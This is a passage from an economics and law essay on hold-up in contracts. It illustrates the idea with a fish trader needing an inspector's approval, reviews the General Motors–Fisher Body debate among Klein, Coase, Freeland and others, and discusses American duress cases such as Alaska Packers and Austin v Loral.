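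4. If the agreement orders release at some set fee in a dispute, the trader gets the same amount whether or not the recorders work. If it orders the port to hold the load, both sides lose, so they renegotiate, and the trader gets 10 more if the recorders work, just as in step 1. A dispute is therefore worth at most 10 more to a trader whose recorders work.
5. If the agreement rewarded working recorders by more than 10, somebody would gain by lying. Either the port would deny that good recorders work, or the trader would claim that useless ones do. The reward can't exceed 10, which the trader would get with no agreement.

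Renegotiation causes the trouble in step 4. If the two sides could commit to letting a disputed load rot, neither would risk a false report. Göller, in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup*, notes that Joel Watson showed in 2007 that contracts can achieve the most when the parties can rule out renegotiation, and the least when they can renegotiate after making their reports.

The argument also assumes that a dispute ends with someone ordering release or refusal. *Contract, Renegotiation, and Hold Up* (Buzard and Watson 2009) instead lets one of the parties decide, with payments that depend on the decision. Suppose the port receives 10 for signing and nothing for refusing, and must choose just before the ship sails. If the recorders work, signing costs the port nothing, so it signs. If they don't, it would lose 10 by signing, so it refuses unless the trader offers more. The trader gets 90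 in the first case and 50 in the second, so the recorders are well worth paying 12 for.

Buzard and Watson find that this approach can fully solve hold-up over cooperative investments when one party invests and the other takes the action that completes the trade. It generally fails when the same party does both. A trader and an inspector fit the first case. However, the model allows only one chance to trade. If the port can refuse at six and reopen the talks at seven, it can ignore the 10 and hold out for 40, which leaves the trader with 60 again. A firm deadline can therefore help the trader once such an agreement is in place.

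In other models, contracts are useful even when the chance to trade lasts. In Evans (2005), *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, one party sets the terms after the investment and the other has an option to accept them that never expires, sometimes with a deposit as security. Negotiations can then have several outcomes, and each side may invest because it expects a worse one if it doesn't. An efficient outcome is possible but not guaranteed, as with the self-fulfilling expectations in Che and Sákovics's model. Che and Sákovics also find that contracts can support cooperative investment by making a failure to trade as costly as possible, particularly for a party that hasn't invested. Urgent approvals seldom leave time for these contracts to work.

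*Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, a laboratory study by Hoppe and Schmitz, found that option contracts improved cooperative investment even where standard theory predicts they won't help. This may be because people treat agreed terms as a reference point for what they deserve.

### Owning the asset, or the decision

The parties can also leave the gaps in a contract and choose who will decide what it doesn't cover. In Grossman and Hart's model, the owner of an asset makes those decisions. Hart and Moore extended the idea to many people and many assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). Owners still have to bargain in these models, but they have better alternatives if talks fail. If the trader owned a cold store at the port, the fish might fetch 50 elsewhere instead of 20, and the inspector's half of the quasi-rent would fall from 40 to 25. The trader would also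 have more reason to invest in anything that keeps its value without the inspector's consent.

Giving an asset to one party means taking it from another, who may then invest less. Ownership also does little to protect an investment that is worthless without consent. For example, owning a cold store does not help with fish that the chain must serve tonight.

Edlin and Reichelstein's results cast doubt on the idea that firms merge to protect a single investor, because an ordinary contract could do that. But Edlin and Reichelstein see a case for merging when both sides invest and courts will award only damages, because the merged firm's headquarters could insist that its divisions perform their agreements with each other.

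The port could also let the trader certify the fish. The trader would then keep the whole 100 and face no hold-up, but there would be no independent check. The port could instead give the right to someone else who has reason to care about bad fish, such as the chain, though the chain might then make demands of its own. A narrower change would be to pass the decision to a second official if the first hasn't answered by four o'clock. This keeps the independent check and removes most of what the first official could gain by stalling, as long as the second official is actually available.

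Hart and Moore (1990) generally advise against giving two people a veto over the same asset, since each can then hold up the other. But Che and Sákovics find that joint ownership can be best for assets that are most useful together if the chance to trade will last, because both sides would lose so much from a breakdown. With a short deadline, avoiding shared vetoes seems safer.

### Do contracts have to be incomplete?

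Economists disagree about whether their theory explains why contracts have gaps. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that being unable to describe the future needn't matter. If the trader and the port can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them, they can agree in the spring on how to share those values, and describe the actual load when it arrives. Suitable rewards and fines would lead them to describe it truthfully. Theorists who assume that the contract has gaps would then need another reason for them.

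Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) and Ilya Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) defended the assumption by pointing to renegotiation. As Evans summarizes them, contracts may again achieve nothing when the parties can't rule out renegotiation and many different goods might turn out to be the right one to trade. Threatening the parties with an outcome they both dislike can't keep their reports honest if they would agree to change it.

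Evans argues that his simple contracts can work even in these complex settings, but Tröger finds that hold-up can be unavoidable in quite simple settings if neither side will accept a loss after the fact. Much of the disagreement depends on whether two parties can bind themselves not to make a new deal that both would prefer. The main models in the dispute also assume that both sides see the same facts before they make their reports, which is doubtful at a port where only the inspector has a thermometer.

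### Future business

An inspector who expects to see the same trader every week has a reason to behave well even without a court. Suppose the inspector has informally promised to take only 20 per load, the amount they would have agreed on before the trader bought any fish. Breaking the promise brings in 40 today, which is 20 more. If the trader then stops coming, the inspector loses 20 on every later load. If each load counts for 0.9 of the one before it, because of impatience and the chance that the trade ends anyway, those future fees are worth 180 today. That is more than the extra 20, so the inspector keeps the promise.

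A single very large load can change this. If the quasi-rent on one shipment is 500 instead of 80, half of it is 250, which is 230 more than the promised 20. That exceeds the 180 at risk, so the inspector breaks the promise. In this example the relationship protects the trader up to a quasi-rent of 400, five times the usual amount. The limit is lower when the inspector cares less about later loads. An inspector who is about to move to another port may break the promise even for an ordinary load.

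Long relationships can still work when they involve a lot of risk. Itoh and Morita cite the American steel maker Nucor, which made one company its sole supplier of scrap and, according to the account they quote, had no trouble for more than a decade.

They also show that a written contract can make an informal promise easier to keep, even when the investment benefits only the other party. Suppose the fish would fetch 30 elsewhere in plain boxes and 20 in the chain's boxes, which cost the trader an extra 5. The chain has all the bargaining power and wants its own boxes. If it informally promises to pay 35, it can gain 15 by breaking its word, because once the fish is in those boxes it can get the load for 20. If it instead signs a contract to pay 30 and informally promises a bonus of 5, it can gain only 5 by breaking its word, so a third as much future business is enough to make it pay the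 bonus. The written price alone would not work, because the trader would get 30 without buying the special boxes.

An approval agreement could be split in the same way. The port could put the fee and the tests in writing and leave only the speed of inspection to trust. But speed matters a great deal when ice is melting, so this may leave the most valuable part of the agreement unprotected.

An inspector who holds up one trader can also lose future business with others through a damaged reputation, but only if those other traders can tell a hold-up from a careful inspection.

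### A second inspector

Competition limits what an approver can demand, just as a second publisher limited what the first could demand from the owner of the printing press. Suppose another inspector on the same quay will sign for a fee of 10, and moving the load to that inspector costs 5. The first inspector can't get more than 15, however large the quasi-rent. For this to protect the trader, the second inspector must be available after the trader has bought the fish, unless the trader fixed the terms in the spring, while there was still a choice of ports.

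Traders may look for the inspector who signs most readily. If inspectors earn more by signing more certificates, competition may lower the standard along with the price. The port could require both inspectors to use the same tests, and send the first inspector's findings to the second with the load. It could also assign the second inspector itself, so that a trader can escape the first inspector's demand without being able to choose a lenient one. These arrangements won't protect the trader if the two inspectors agree on what to demand.

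### When consent cannot be sold

Most of these models let the investor pay the approver. Public officials usually may not sell decisions, so a payment that would be an ordinary contract term between two companies can be a bribe when it goes to an inspector. A port can charge a lawful fee under published rules, but the money goes to the office and gives the inspector no personal reason to sign. The arrangement that paid the port 10 for signing would therefore not work on an inspector with a fixed salary. Bonuses for prompt consent and rules that divide the gains from renegotiation have the same problem.

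Remedies that don't depend on paying the approver carry over better to public officials. A public body can publish its criteria, set a deadline, name a substitute and move the decision to another office. Officials can also have reason to care about future dealings, but it has to come from things like promotion and the risk of a complaint, since they may not lawfully profit from the trader's next load.

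The ban on selling consent may even help the investor. Hausch and Che's negative result depends on the parties being free to renegotiate. Private parties cannot commit not to, but an official who may not bargain over a decision comes closer to that commitment. If the rule is that fish below two degrees may leave, the inspector cannot lawfully offer the trader a different deal. The ban also blocks some useful bargains, such as paying an inspector to stay late for a sound load, and it is harder to enforce when the inspector asks for cheap canteen fish instead of money.

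## The case of General Motors and Fisher Body

An agreement that protects one side from hold-up can expose the other side to it. Economists usually illustrate this with General Motors, which agreed in 1919 to buy its car bodies from Fisher Body, a Detroit company run by six brothers. General Motors bought the whole company in 1926. In 1978, Klein, Crawford and Alchian presented the purchase as an escape from hold-up. Other scholars have since examined the records, and many of them doubt that Fisher held up General Motors.

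Much of the evidence comes from an antitrust suit that the US government brought in 1949 against the chemical company du Pont, a large shareholder in General Motors. This evidence includes letters and agreements from the time of the events, as well as testimony from executives recalling them more than 25 years later.

### From supplier to subsidiary

In 1919 only about a tenth of new American cars had closed bodies, and General Motors did not know how to make them. Freeland (2000) recounts in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* that General Motors' managers feared falling behind when Ford placed a large order with Fisher Body. They tried at least twice to hire four of the Fisher brothers, who preferred to stay together in the family business. General Motors then bought into the business.

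General Motors paid $27.6 million for 60 percent of Fisher Body, but this did not give it control. Its shares went into a voting trust for five years, and the trust's four trustees, one of them Fred Fisher, could act only if they all agreed. The Fisher brothers promised to stay for the same five years.

General Motors also promised to buy nearly all its bodies from Fisher for ten years, while Fisher remained free to sell to other carmakers. The price was Fisher's cost plus 17.6 percent. Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, explains that "cost" meant variable cost, such as labour, and that the 17.6 percent was presumably meant to cover plant and overheads. Fisher could not charge General Motors more than it charged others for similar bodies, and arbitrators would settle price disputes. The contract also required modern and efficient methods, according to Brooks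 in *The holdup game*, but it didn't say where Fisher should put new plants or who should pay for them.

That gap first mattered in 1922, when Chevrolet sales were rising and General Motors wanted smaller body plants beside its assembly plants. Fisher resisted, then agreed after General Motors took on half of the extra capital spending, and the price formula stayed the same.

The voting trust and the brothers' employment contracts expired in October 1924. The brothers agreed to stay on and received a stake in General Motors' stock plan for managers in place of their share of Fisher's profits.

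Demand then grew quickly. General Motors made about 587,000 vehicles in 1924, 836,000 in 1925 and 1.23 million in 1926. Over the same years, closed bodies rose from 43 to 72 percent of the industry's sales. General Motors wanted Fisher to build a large plant in Flint, Michigan, beside the Buick factory. Fisher preferred to keep shipping Buick bodies from Detroit, 57 miles away.

The two companies had not settled this when General Motors bought the remaining 40 percent of Fisher in June 1926. According to Freeland's figures, General Motors paid $136 million in its own shares for stock with a market value of $92.3 million. It soon opened a body plant in Flint and later closed Fisher's main plant in Detroit.

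### The hold-up account

In 1919 Fisher was about to build a great deal of capacity for one customer, General Motors. Once Fisher had built it, General Motors could have threatened to buy elsewhere unless Fisher cut its prices. General Motors' ten-year promise to buy from Fisher removed that threat. But it also left General Motors unable to buy elsewhere if Fisher raised prices or let quality slip, which the price formula was supposed to prevent.

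Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that the formula failed. In Klein's fuller 1988 account, Fisher exploited it by using methods that needed too much labour and by refusing to put its plants near those of General Motors. Suppose the labour, materials and freight for one body cost $100, so that General Motors pays $117.60 under the formula. If making the body in a distant plant adds $10 to the cost, the price rises by $11.76. Fisher recovers the $10 and keeps another $1.76. This is a very wasteful way to take money from a customer, since General Motors loses nearly seven dollars for each dollar that Fisher gains.

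Klein compared the situation to building a house on rented land. A long lease stops the landowner from raising the rent once the house is up. But the landowner may still control the water supply, or close the road on the pretext of repairs, and the tenant can't move the house. Klein thought the hold-up the contract made possible was probably much larger than the one it prevented. Without the contract, Fisher stood to lose only the part of its investment that it couldn't use to serve other customers, whereas a carmaker without bodies could lose its whole business.

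Klein argues that Fisher behaved well for years because reputation and the prospect of future orders were enough to prevent a hold-up. He calls the conditions under which this is true the contract's "self-enforcing range". In his view, the boom in closed bodies pushed Fisher out of that range, much as the inspector's informal promise holds only until an unusually large load comes along.

Klein himself raised a difficulty with this account in 2000. The boom made a hold-up more profitable, but it also made future orders from General Motors more valuable. Fisher should therefore have been more tempted only if it expected growth to slow, which Klein thought unlikely. He suggested instead that closed bodies had become so important that Fisher could now threaten the whole of General Motors, while the company was struggling to secure its market position. This explanation is plausible, but it is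 a guess about Fisher's calculations.

### Where the plants stood

The claim about distant plants was easy to check and turned out to be wrong. Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article *The Nature of the Firm* had started economists asking why firms make some things and buy others, had never believed the hold-up story, since he thought contracts and the need for future business usually restrained such behaviour. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), he argued that Fisher had not put its plants far away and that the brothers were very unlikely to have used inefficient methods.

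*Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) counts five independently written papers published in 2000 that challenged the original account. Klein's own paper from that year lists 14 body plants that Fisher built or bought between 1919 and 1924, 12 of them near General Motors factories. Klein complained that Coase had missed five of the 14, but he accepted Coase's conclusion.

The evidence that Fisher Body used inefficient methods was also weak. Brooks points to signs that Fisher used up-to-date equipment. Freeland found no support for the charge except statements that Alfred Sloan, the former head of General Motors, made decades later in the antitrust suit.

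Klein replied by changing the date of the hold-up to 1925 and 1926. He now said that the contract had worked well for five years and that the hold-up was Fisher's refusal to build a plant in Flint. He argued that shipping bodies from Detroit was the inefficient method. It used more labour and freight, on which Fisher earned its 17.6 percent, and it saved Fisher from investing in a new plant. Klein also denied that Flint was just one plant among many, noting that it became the largest car-body plant in the world.

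Nobody denies that the two companies disagreed about Flint, or that this troubled General Motors. Sloan testified that the contract had become "burdensome", that its prices were no longer competitive, and that Fisher's unwillingness to invest had handicapped General Motors considerably. When Coase visited the United States in 1931–32, an executive told him that General Motors had merged with Fisher to make sure that the body plants were near the assembly plants. Coase still regarded Flint as a normal business dispute.

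Fisher had ordinary reasons to say no. Freeland notes that its Detroit factory was by far its biggest and also served other important customers, including Chrysler. Klein himself pointed out that the supply contract had only four years left and that a body plant in Flint would have been of little use to anyone but General Motors, which could have held up Fisher when the contract ended. A loan from General Motors would not have removed this danger, since Fisher would still have owned the plant and owed the repayments after 1929.

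So General Motors was asking Fisher to make the kind of investment that invites hold-up. Klein answers that Fisher could have asked for a longer contract first. In his account, Fisher instead went on supplying bodies from Detroit at General Motors' expense, which strengthened its bargaining position, and General Motors eventually paid it off by buying the company at a high price. The demand for a payoff is the weakest step in his argument of 2000, because he infers it from Fisher's conduct and the price, and quotes no letter in which Fisher offered to build in Flint in return for money.

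The price is also hard to interpret, because General Motors may have paid a premium to end a hold-up or to keep the Fisher brothers. Freeland found that du Pont's representatives wanted to lower the price of Fisher's shares by selling some on the open market, and that Sloan stopped them because he feared the brothers would leave.

### Could General Motors have overruled Fisher?

Freeland's most direct objection is that General Motors had control of Fisher once the voting trust ended in October 1924 and it could vote its 60 percent of the shares. If Fisher had been wasting General Motors' money, General Motors could have stopped it, but did not.

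Klein replied that a majority of the shares was not enough. General Motors named only half of Fisher's directors and two of the seven members of the executive committee that ran most of its business. If General Motors had cancelled a contract that was very profitable for Fisher, the other shareholders might have sued. Sloan testified that General Motors could not adjust the terms because it had to respect the 40 percent of Fisher it did not own. His testimony supports Klein, but it is evidence of what Sloan believed, or remembered believing, rather than of what a court would have decided.

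The price formula may also have changed by then. The historians Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury wrote that the companies dropped cost-plus pricing in 1924, when they renewed the brothers' employment contracts. If so, Fisher could no longer have profited by adding to its costs. Klein checked the documents behind this claim and found that they dealt only with the employment contracts. He also cites a May 1926 letter in which Fisher's board told shareholders that the 1919 contract had been "exceedingly profitable" and would need renewing in 1929. Freeland, who had considered the letter, thought exclusive purchasing might have continued while the pricing changed. The letter doesn't rule this out, but together with Sloan's testimony it makes Klein's reading more likely.

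Freeland also argued that the brothers had no reason to exploit General Motors after 1924, because their pay now depended on its shares. Klein calculated that the brothers' stake in the managers' plan amounted to about 1.6 percent of General Motors, while they owned about 20 percent of Fisher. They would gain much more from a dollar that moved from General Motors to Fisher than they would lose as part-owners of General Motors.

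But the same kind of arithmetic suggests that the damage was limited. General Motors owned 60 percent of Fisher, so only 40 cents of every dollar Fisher overcharged it went to other shareholders. Money spent on needless freight was a complete loss, but Buick bodies were shipped only 57 miles.

### Other reasons to merge

In *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000), Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber argued that the two companies had trusted each other, and that General Motors bought Fisher to coordinate production, secure its supply of bodies and make use of the brothers' talents as managers, rather than to escape hold-up. They also disputed that Fisher's investments tied it to General Motors, since workers still built the bodies around wooden frames.

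Klein answered that closed bodies needed costly dies to shape the metal panels, even when the frames were wooden, and that a plant's location could tie it to one customer whatever it made. He later gave up part of this answer. In *Asset specificity and holdups*, a short summary of his revised account, he says that General Motors bought and owned the dies, so Fisher's important commitment was its capacity.

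Klein responded to the argument about trust by pointing out that Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber had not discussed Flint. The wish to coordinate, or to keep the Fisher brothers, explains why General Motors wanted a close relationship with Fisher Body but not why it had to own the company. The merger did not reduce the distance from Detroit. In Klein's view, ownership helped because General Motors could now give instructions without relying on a contract that someone could use against it.

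Freeland's explanation emphasizes timing. By 1925 carmakers were competing on style and bringing out new models every year, so bodies had become central to General Motors' plans. Fisher could not keep up with demand. By February 1925 Chevrolet was losing sales for lack of bodies, and by September it had to cut production. Meanwhile, Fisher was spending about $600,000 to expand a subsidiary's plants, largely to serve Chrysler. General Motors wanted all of Fisher's capacity, both for its own use and to keep it from rivals. Its owners also worried that the Fisher brothers might sell their shares to a hostile buyer.

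Klein too used the Chrysler work, as evidence that Fisher had money to invest and chose not to spend it on General Motors. The facts fit both readings, since a company that builds for a second customer while its largest customer runs short may be applying pressure or may just want another customer.

Victor Goldberg raised a more basic doubt in 2008, when he argued that the supply contract was unenforceable. Klein's account assumes that a court would have held General Motors to its promise to buy only from Fisher. If no court would have done so, General Motors was legally free to buy elsewhere.

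Two things weaken this objection. People bargain according to what they believe, and Sloan testified that General Motors considered itself bound. The company would also have needed time to find enough bodies elsewhere, and in 1925 it was already short of them. But if Fisher's power came from that shortage rather than from the clause that protected Fisher, the case would no longer show that contracts can cause a hold-up, even if General Motors suffered one.

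### The brothers as employees

The most explicit demand in the case came after the merger. The Fisher brothers had received about $68 million for their shares, mostly in General Motors stock, and had used it to invest heavily in the stock market. The Depression ruined them, and in 1931 they sold 500,000 General Motors shares at $24 each to pay their debts.

In 1933 the Fisher brothers asked General Motors or du Pont for the right to buy 200,000 General Motors shares at $40, the price at the time. They expected the shares to rise. Both companies refused, although General Motors gave them a larger part in its stock plan. In March 1934 the brothers announced that all of them would leave at once unless the companies did something. Sloan agreed to options on 100,000 shares. When du Pont's lawyers advised that neither company could legally grant them, senior officers of both provided the options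 from their own holdings. One of the du Ponts wrote that the demand was "almost a 'hold up'".

Freeland explains that the threat worked because the brothers had deliberately kept the body business separate and hardly anyone else at General Motors understood it. Most of the large independent body makers had also disappeared since the merger, and the brothers timed their demand to coincide with a new product policy that relied even more on the styling of closed bodies.

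Freeland concludes that the merger solved the problem of where to build plants but made General Motors more vulnerable to the people who ran them. In 1934, General Motors and du Pont executives feared that the Fisher brothers would go to a competitor and take the workforce with them. This conflicts with Klein's 1988 argument that buying Fisher Body had ended the danger of hold-up, because the knowledge of how to make bodies lay with the whole workforce and a few managers could not take a whole workforce with them.

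Klein doubted that this was a hold-up, or at least that it was as clear a case as Flint. The brothers had no employment contract to break. They had also lost the shares that had given them a reason to work hard, so General Motors might have wanted to replace those shares anyway. Klein valued the options at about $1.1 million, which was small compared with what the brothers had received in 1926. These are fair points about the size of the concession, but Klein's own definition of hold-up doesn't require a broken contract. On that definition, 1934 looks like the stronger example. The brothers made an open threat and got a concession for dropping it, and one of the people they threatened described it that way in a letter.

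Sloan could have prevented the hold-up by having other managers learn the body business. Freeland found that Sloan deliberately left the Fisher brothers alone because he thought he would lose their loyalty if he interfered. After 1934, General Motors released the options over three years to give the brothers a reason to stay, made the two eldest retire, and began running the division itself.

### The threat and the deal

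Klein changed his account again in 2007, placing the hold-up in 1922. The blog post *Klein v. Coase III* (2007) quotes him as saying that this "reconciles all the available evidence", including the evidence that Fisher had not put any plants in the wrong place.

In this version, Fisher threatened not to build beside the Chevrolet plants. General Motors could not buy bodies elsewhere, so it offered to pay half the cost of the new plants. In return, Fisher built them where General Motors wanted.

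The price formula turned this into a large gain for Fisher. Suppose the new plants cost $1,000 and make bodies with a variable cost of $1,000 a year. The 17.6 percent surcharge brings Fisher $176 a year towards overheads and profit. That is 17.6 percent of Fisher's investment if it paid for the plants itself, and 35.2 percent if General Motors paid half. Fisher gains without any waste of labour or freight, and General Motors pays the same price for each body even though it has also paid for half of the plant that the surcharge was meant to cover.

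Klein thinks this is to be expected, because two well-informed parties who can bargain easily have no reason to waste money they could divide. Klein says Flint took longer because General Motors was also negotiating to buy the rest of Fisher and refused to pay a price that reflected the extra profits Fisher had been making since 1922.

| Version | When the hold-up happened | How Fisher carried it out | Main difficulty |
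|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues (1978), Klein (1988) | By 1924 | Inefficient methods and distant plants | The plants were not distant, and little evidence supports the inefficiency |
| Klein (2000) | 1925–26 | Refusing to build in Flint | Fisher had good business reasons to refuse |
| Klein (2007) | 1922 | Making General Motors pay half the cost of new plants | The payment may have been fair compensation |

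Brooks thinks it was fair compensation, or at least could have been. The 1919 contract did not require Fisher to build small plants beside its customer's factories, and this was not normal practice in the industry. Moving out of Detroit and Cleveland would also have weakened Fisher's position with other carmakers. Klein argued that Fisher had little to fear from General Motors while the exclusive contract still had seven years to run. But, as Brooks points out, that contract did not protect Fisher's business with other customers, and competent managers would have taken the harm to that business into account.

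Brooks also doubts that General Motors was so helpless. The contract let it use other suppliers, or make its own bodies, if Fisher could not supply enough "through lack of facilities or for other reasons". General Motors could have declined to help pay for new plants and then used this clause if Fisher fell short. But it would have had to find a supplier with spare capacity and wait while that supplier prepared to make the bodies.

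The argument about 1922 is therefore about whether General Motors paid too much. If half the cost of the plants roughly compensated Fisher for the risk and lost business of moving, General Motors paid a fair price for something the contract had never promised it. If it was much more than that, the excess looks like hold-up. The finished plants would look the same either way, so their locations can't show which happened.

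The new version also conflicts with Klein's earlier ones. In 1988 he said that General Motors had bought out Fisher on terms highly favourable to Fisher, and in 2000 he described the purchase as the payoff for the hold-up. In *Asset specificity and holdups*, he says that the terms of 1926 gave Fisher no continuing return from the hold-up. Klein has now found a hold-up in three different sets of events, which is a reason for caution about the third, even though researchers should revise their accounts as evidence comes in.

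Part of the dispute is over what the term means, so two people could agree on every fact about Flint and still disagree about whether a hold-up occurred there. Coase treated opportunism as something close to fraud, and saw none in this case. Klein says a hold-up occurs when one side exploits a gap in the contract, even without deception.

### The supplier that General Motors did not buy

Coase's favourite comparison was A. O. Smith, which made car frames for General Motors in the same years. Sykuta (2009) explains in *GM vs. TCE* that Coase pointed out that Smith had also made highly specific investments, yet General Motors never bought it. If specific investments lead to hold-up, and hold-up leads to mergers, General Motors should have bought Smith as it did Fisher.

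In 1988 Klein answered in a footnote that frames were different from bodies. He argued that a frame maker gains more from producing on a very large scale, so it made sense for Smith to supply several carmakers. The equipment was apparently also less tied to any one buyer. As evidence that bodies didn't need the same scale, he noted that Fisher supplied only General Motors after the merger. This evidence is weak because the merger itself drove away the other customers. Fisher had earlier sold bodies to Ford, Hudson and Chrysler. But Fisher's board put General Motors' share of its business at about 90 percent in 1926, so Fisher was already close to having a single customer.

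More generally, Klein answers that his theory never said every such supplier must merge. Specific investments make a merger more likely, but companies can avoid one if they have enough future business at stake. He gives the example of Japanese carmakers, which rely on short, loosely written contracts with their parts suppliers and on the threat of not renewing them. Ford, which kept buying bodies from outside firms until 1939, instead paid for the special tools itself and insisted on seeing the suppliers' accounts.

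Ford did less well in the 1990s, when it made Lear the only supplier of seats for its new Taurus. The seats needed major changes, and at one point Lear asked for another $4 million for engineering and $70 more per seat. Ford had no other supplier to turn to. Klein cites this as a rigid contract that failed, and it resembles his account of Fisher, although the Ford story comes from a journalist's book and not from the companies' files.

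General Motors bought Fisher, which had the scarce designers and the strategic product, but left Smith, which made frames, independent. This comparison shows that specific investments alone can't explain what happened to Fisher, though it doesn't refute Klein. It fits Freeland's explanation at least as well as Klein's.

### What carries over to approvals

The writers now agree on the main terms of the 1919 contract, on where the early plants were, and that the merger ended a real disagreement about Flint. They still dispute whether General Motors could have overruled Fisher in 1925, and whether Fisher asked for more in 1922 than its own costs justified. The first version of the hold-up story has failed, while the two later versions remain possible but unproved.

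Even a proven hold-up at Fisher would be weak evidence of how often hold-up happens, because Klein, Crawford and Alchian picked the case to illustrate a theory. The case is better evidence of how hard hold-up is to identify. The scholars who debated it had contracts, letters and sworn testimony, and after several decades they still could not agree on whether hold-up had happened.

Fisher was also a supplier, with no formal right to approve or refuse anything that General Motors had prepared. But when General Motors wanted plants in new places, it needed Fisher's agreement, which the contract had not secured in advance, and it had promised not to buy bodies from anyone else. On that one question, General Motors was in much the same position as the trader on the quay.

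To agree, Fisher would have had to put money into buildings and risk losing its other customers, so its reluctance has an innocent explanation. An approver, by contrast, usually gives up much less by signing. An approver who demands something in return therefore has less of an excuse, unless signing carries a real risk of blame if the action goes wrong.

A rule that only one inspector may certify a trader's loads works much like the exclusive contract of 1919. It protects the inspector's independence, as the contract protected Fisher's investment, but it also leaves the trader without an alternative if the inspector asks for a favour.

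The 1934 episode suggests that an approver can extract concessions even as an employee. General Motors had authority over the Fisher brothers, but that did not help while they were the only people who understood the work. An organization whose only qualified reviewer is an employee may be in the same position.

Klein's distinction between the threat and the deal matters even if he is wrong about 1922. When the investor gives in quickly, there is no delay or refusal to show that a hold-up took place. A port that checked only for spoiled fish and missing signatures would find nothing wrong if an inspector signed every sound load on time while the inspector's canteen bought its fish very cheaply.

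## Court cases and public decisions where consent was traded for concessions

Hold-up usually reaches court when someone who gave in to a demand later refuses to pay or asks for the money back. The judge must then decide whether the new terms came from a threat or from an honest change of plan. American courts have decided many such disputes between private parties. Since 1987, the US Supreme Court has developed a different test for conditions that officials attach to permits.

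### Salmon, gears and ice

In 1900 the Alaska Packers' Association, a salmon canning company, hired fishermen in San Francisco for the season at Pyramid Harbor, Alaska. Each man was to get $50, plus two cents for every red salmon he helped catch. The company had about $150,000 invested in the cannery. On May 19, with the short season just opening, the men stopped work and demanded $100 instead of $50. The company could not get replacements to such a remote place in time. After three days the superintendent gave in, though he told the men he had no authority to change their contracts. When they returned to San Francisco, the company refused to pay more than the original wage. Occidental College's *Case brief* reproduces much of the opinion in the lawsuit that followed, *Alaska Packers v. Domenico* (1902).

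The fishermen won at trial and lost on appeal. American contract law normally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return, called consideration. The appeals court held that the men had given nothing, because they had promised only work they already owed. It added that enforcing the new wage would reward bad faith, and that the men probably could not have paid damages for walking out.

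This rule is easy to apply because a court doesn't have to ask whether the demand was reasonable. But the men said they made their demand because the company had given them defective nets. A man had to help catch 2,500 salmon to earn the amount of his fixed wage again, so bad nets could have cost him a lot. The trial judge didn't believe them. He thought it obvious that a company with so much capital at stake would want to catch as many fish as possible.

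Threedy (2001), in *A Fish Story*, points out that the judge never considered that there might be too many fish, or that the cannery might be saving money on equipment. A cannery that is already packing all the salmon it can handle loses little when some escape, while the men lose two cents on each. Alternatively, she suggests in a passage quoted in H2O's *A note about Alaska Packers v. Domenico*, the nets may have suited that harbour but looked wrong to men who were mostly new to Alaska and not fluent in English. In that case the men were mistaken rather than opportunistic. She also challenges the assumption that the company was at their mercy. Like Fisher Body, the case is a standard example of hold-up that looks less certain after a study of the records.

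The facts are better established in a dispute between two manufacturers, Loral and Austin Instrument. In 1965 the Navy gave Loral a $6 million contract for radar sets, under which Loral owed damages for late delivery and the Navy could cancel. Austin, a much smaller company, supplied 23 of the 40 gear parts Loral needed. A year later Loral won a second Navy contract and told Austin it would get orders only for the parts on which it bid lowest. Austin insisted on all 40. The next day it threatened to stop deliveries under the first contract unless Loral gave it the whole new order and paid more for the old one, including for parts already delivered, and it then stopped delivering.

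Loral asked all ten gear makers on its list of approved vendors. The best offer was to start deliveries in October, but Loral needed gears for radar sets due in September, so it accepted Austin's terms. A year later, three days after Austin's last delivery, Loral asked for its money back.

The New York Court of Appeals held by four votes to three in *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (1971) that this was a classic case of economic duress, because a wrongful threat had left Loral without a free choice. Besides a threat to break the contract, the threatened party must show that it couldn't get the goods elsewhere and that suing for breach would not have been an adequate remedy. It must also object promptly, but the court accepted that Loral had good reason to keep quiet while Austin could still stop deliveries.

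The dissenting judges thought the facts were less clear. Austin said Loral had broken an understanding about which parts it would buy, and that the talk of stopping work concerned its usual holiday closure. A trade registry listed many gear makers that Loral had never called.

Loral recovered only part of what it had conceded. The court awarded it the price increases on the first contract, about $22,250. Loral made no claim over the second order, which covered all 40 parts and may have been worth more to Austin than the higher prices. It still had to pay Austin about $17,750 due on that order.

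In *Goebel v. Linn* (1882), the Michigan Supreme Court upheld a price increase that an ice company had obtained from a Detroit brewery during their contract. The Belle Isle Ice Company had agreed to supply all the ice the brewery needed until January 1881, at $1.75 a ton, or $2 if ice was scarce. The winter ice crop failed, and in May 1880 the company told the brewers it supplied that it would deliver no more at the old price. It asked for $5 and settled for $3.50. August Goebel, one of the brewery's owners, testified that two days without ice would have spoiled beer worth about $15,000. He also said that other sellers had offered him boatloads of ice that spring, but that the company had told him not to buy because it would fill his contract, and had then "waited just long enough not to give us a chance".

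Justice Cooley gave several reasons for letting the price stand. Holding the ice company to its contracts after the crop failure might have ruined it, and a ruined supplier would have been no use to the brewers. The price was probably fair for that season, and the brewery had paid it for nearly eight months without doing anything to protect itself. Cooley admitted that he didn't know whether the company had really been close to ruin. He repeated Goebel's testimony about the boats but gave it little weight, although it suggests that the company had helped to create the emergency. The contract also already had a price for scarcity, so the two sides had foreseen a poor crop, if not a complete failure.

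Another of the company's customers did better later that year, in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Endriss v. Belle Isle Ice Co*. The customer, a brewer who had agreed to pay $4 a ton, argued that he had bought the ice only to limit his losses and had never given up his right to sue over the original contract. The court sent that question to a jury. So a person who pays in an emergency may still be able to claim damages if the new agreement did not replace the old one.

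### How courts separate duress from adjustment

Five questions do most of the work in these cases:

1. Did the party that asked for more threaten to do something it had no right to do?
2. Could the other party have got what it needed elsewhere in time?
3. Would an ordinary lawsuit have been an adequate remedy?
4. Did the party that gave in object as soon as it was safe to do so?
5. Had something changed that neither side expected, and does the new price reflect that change?

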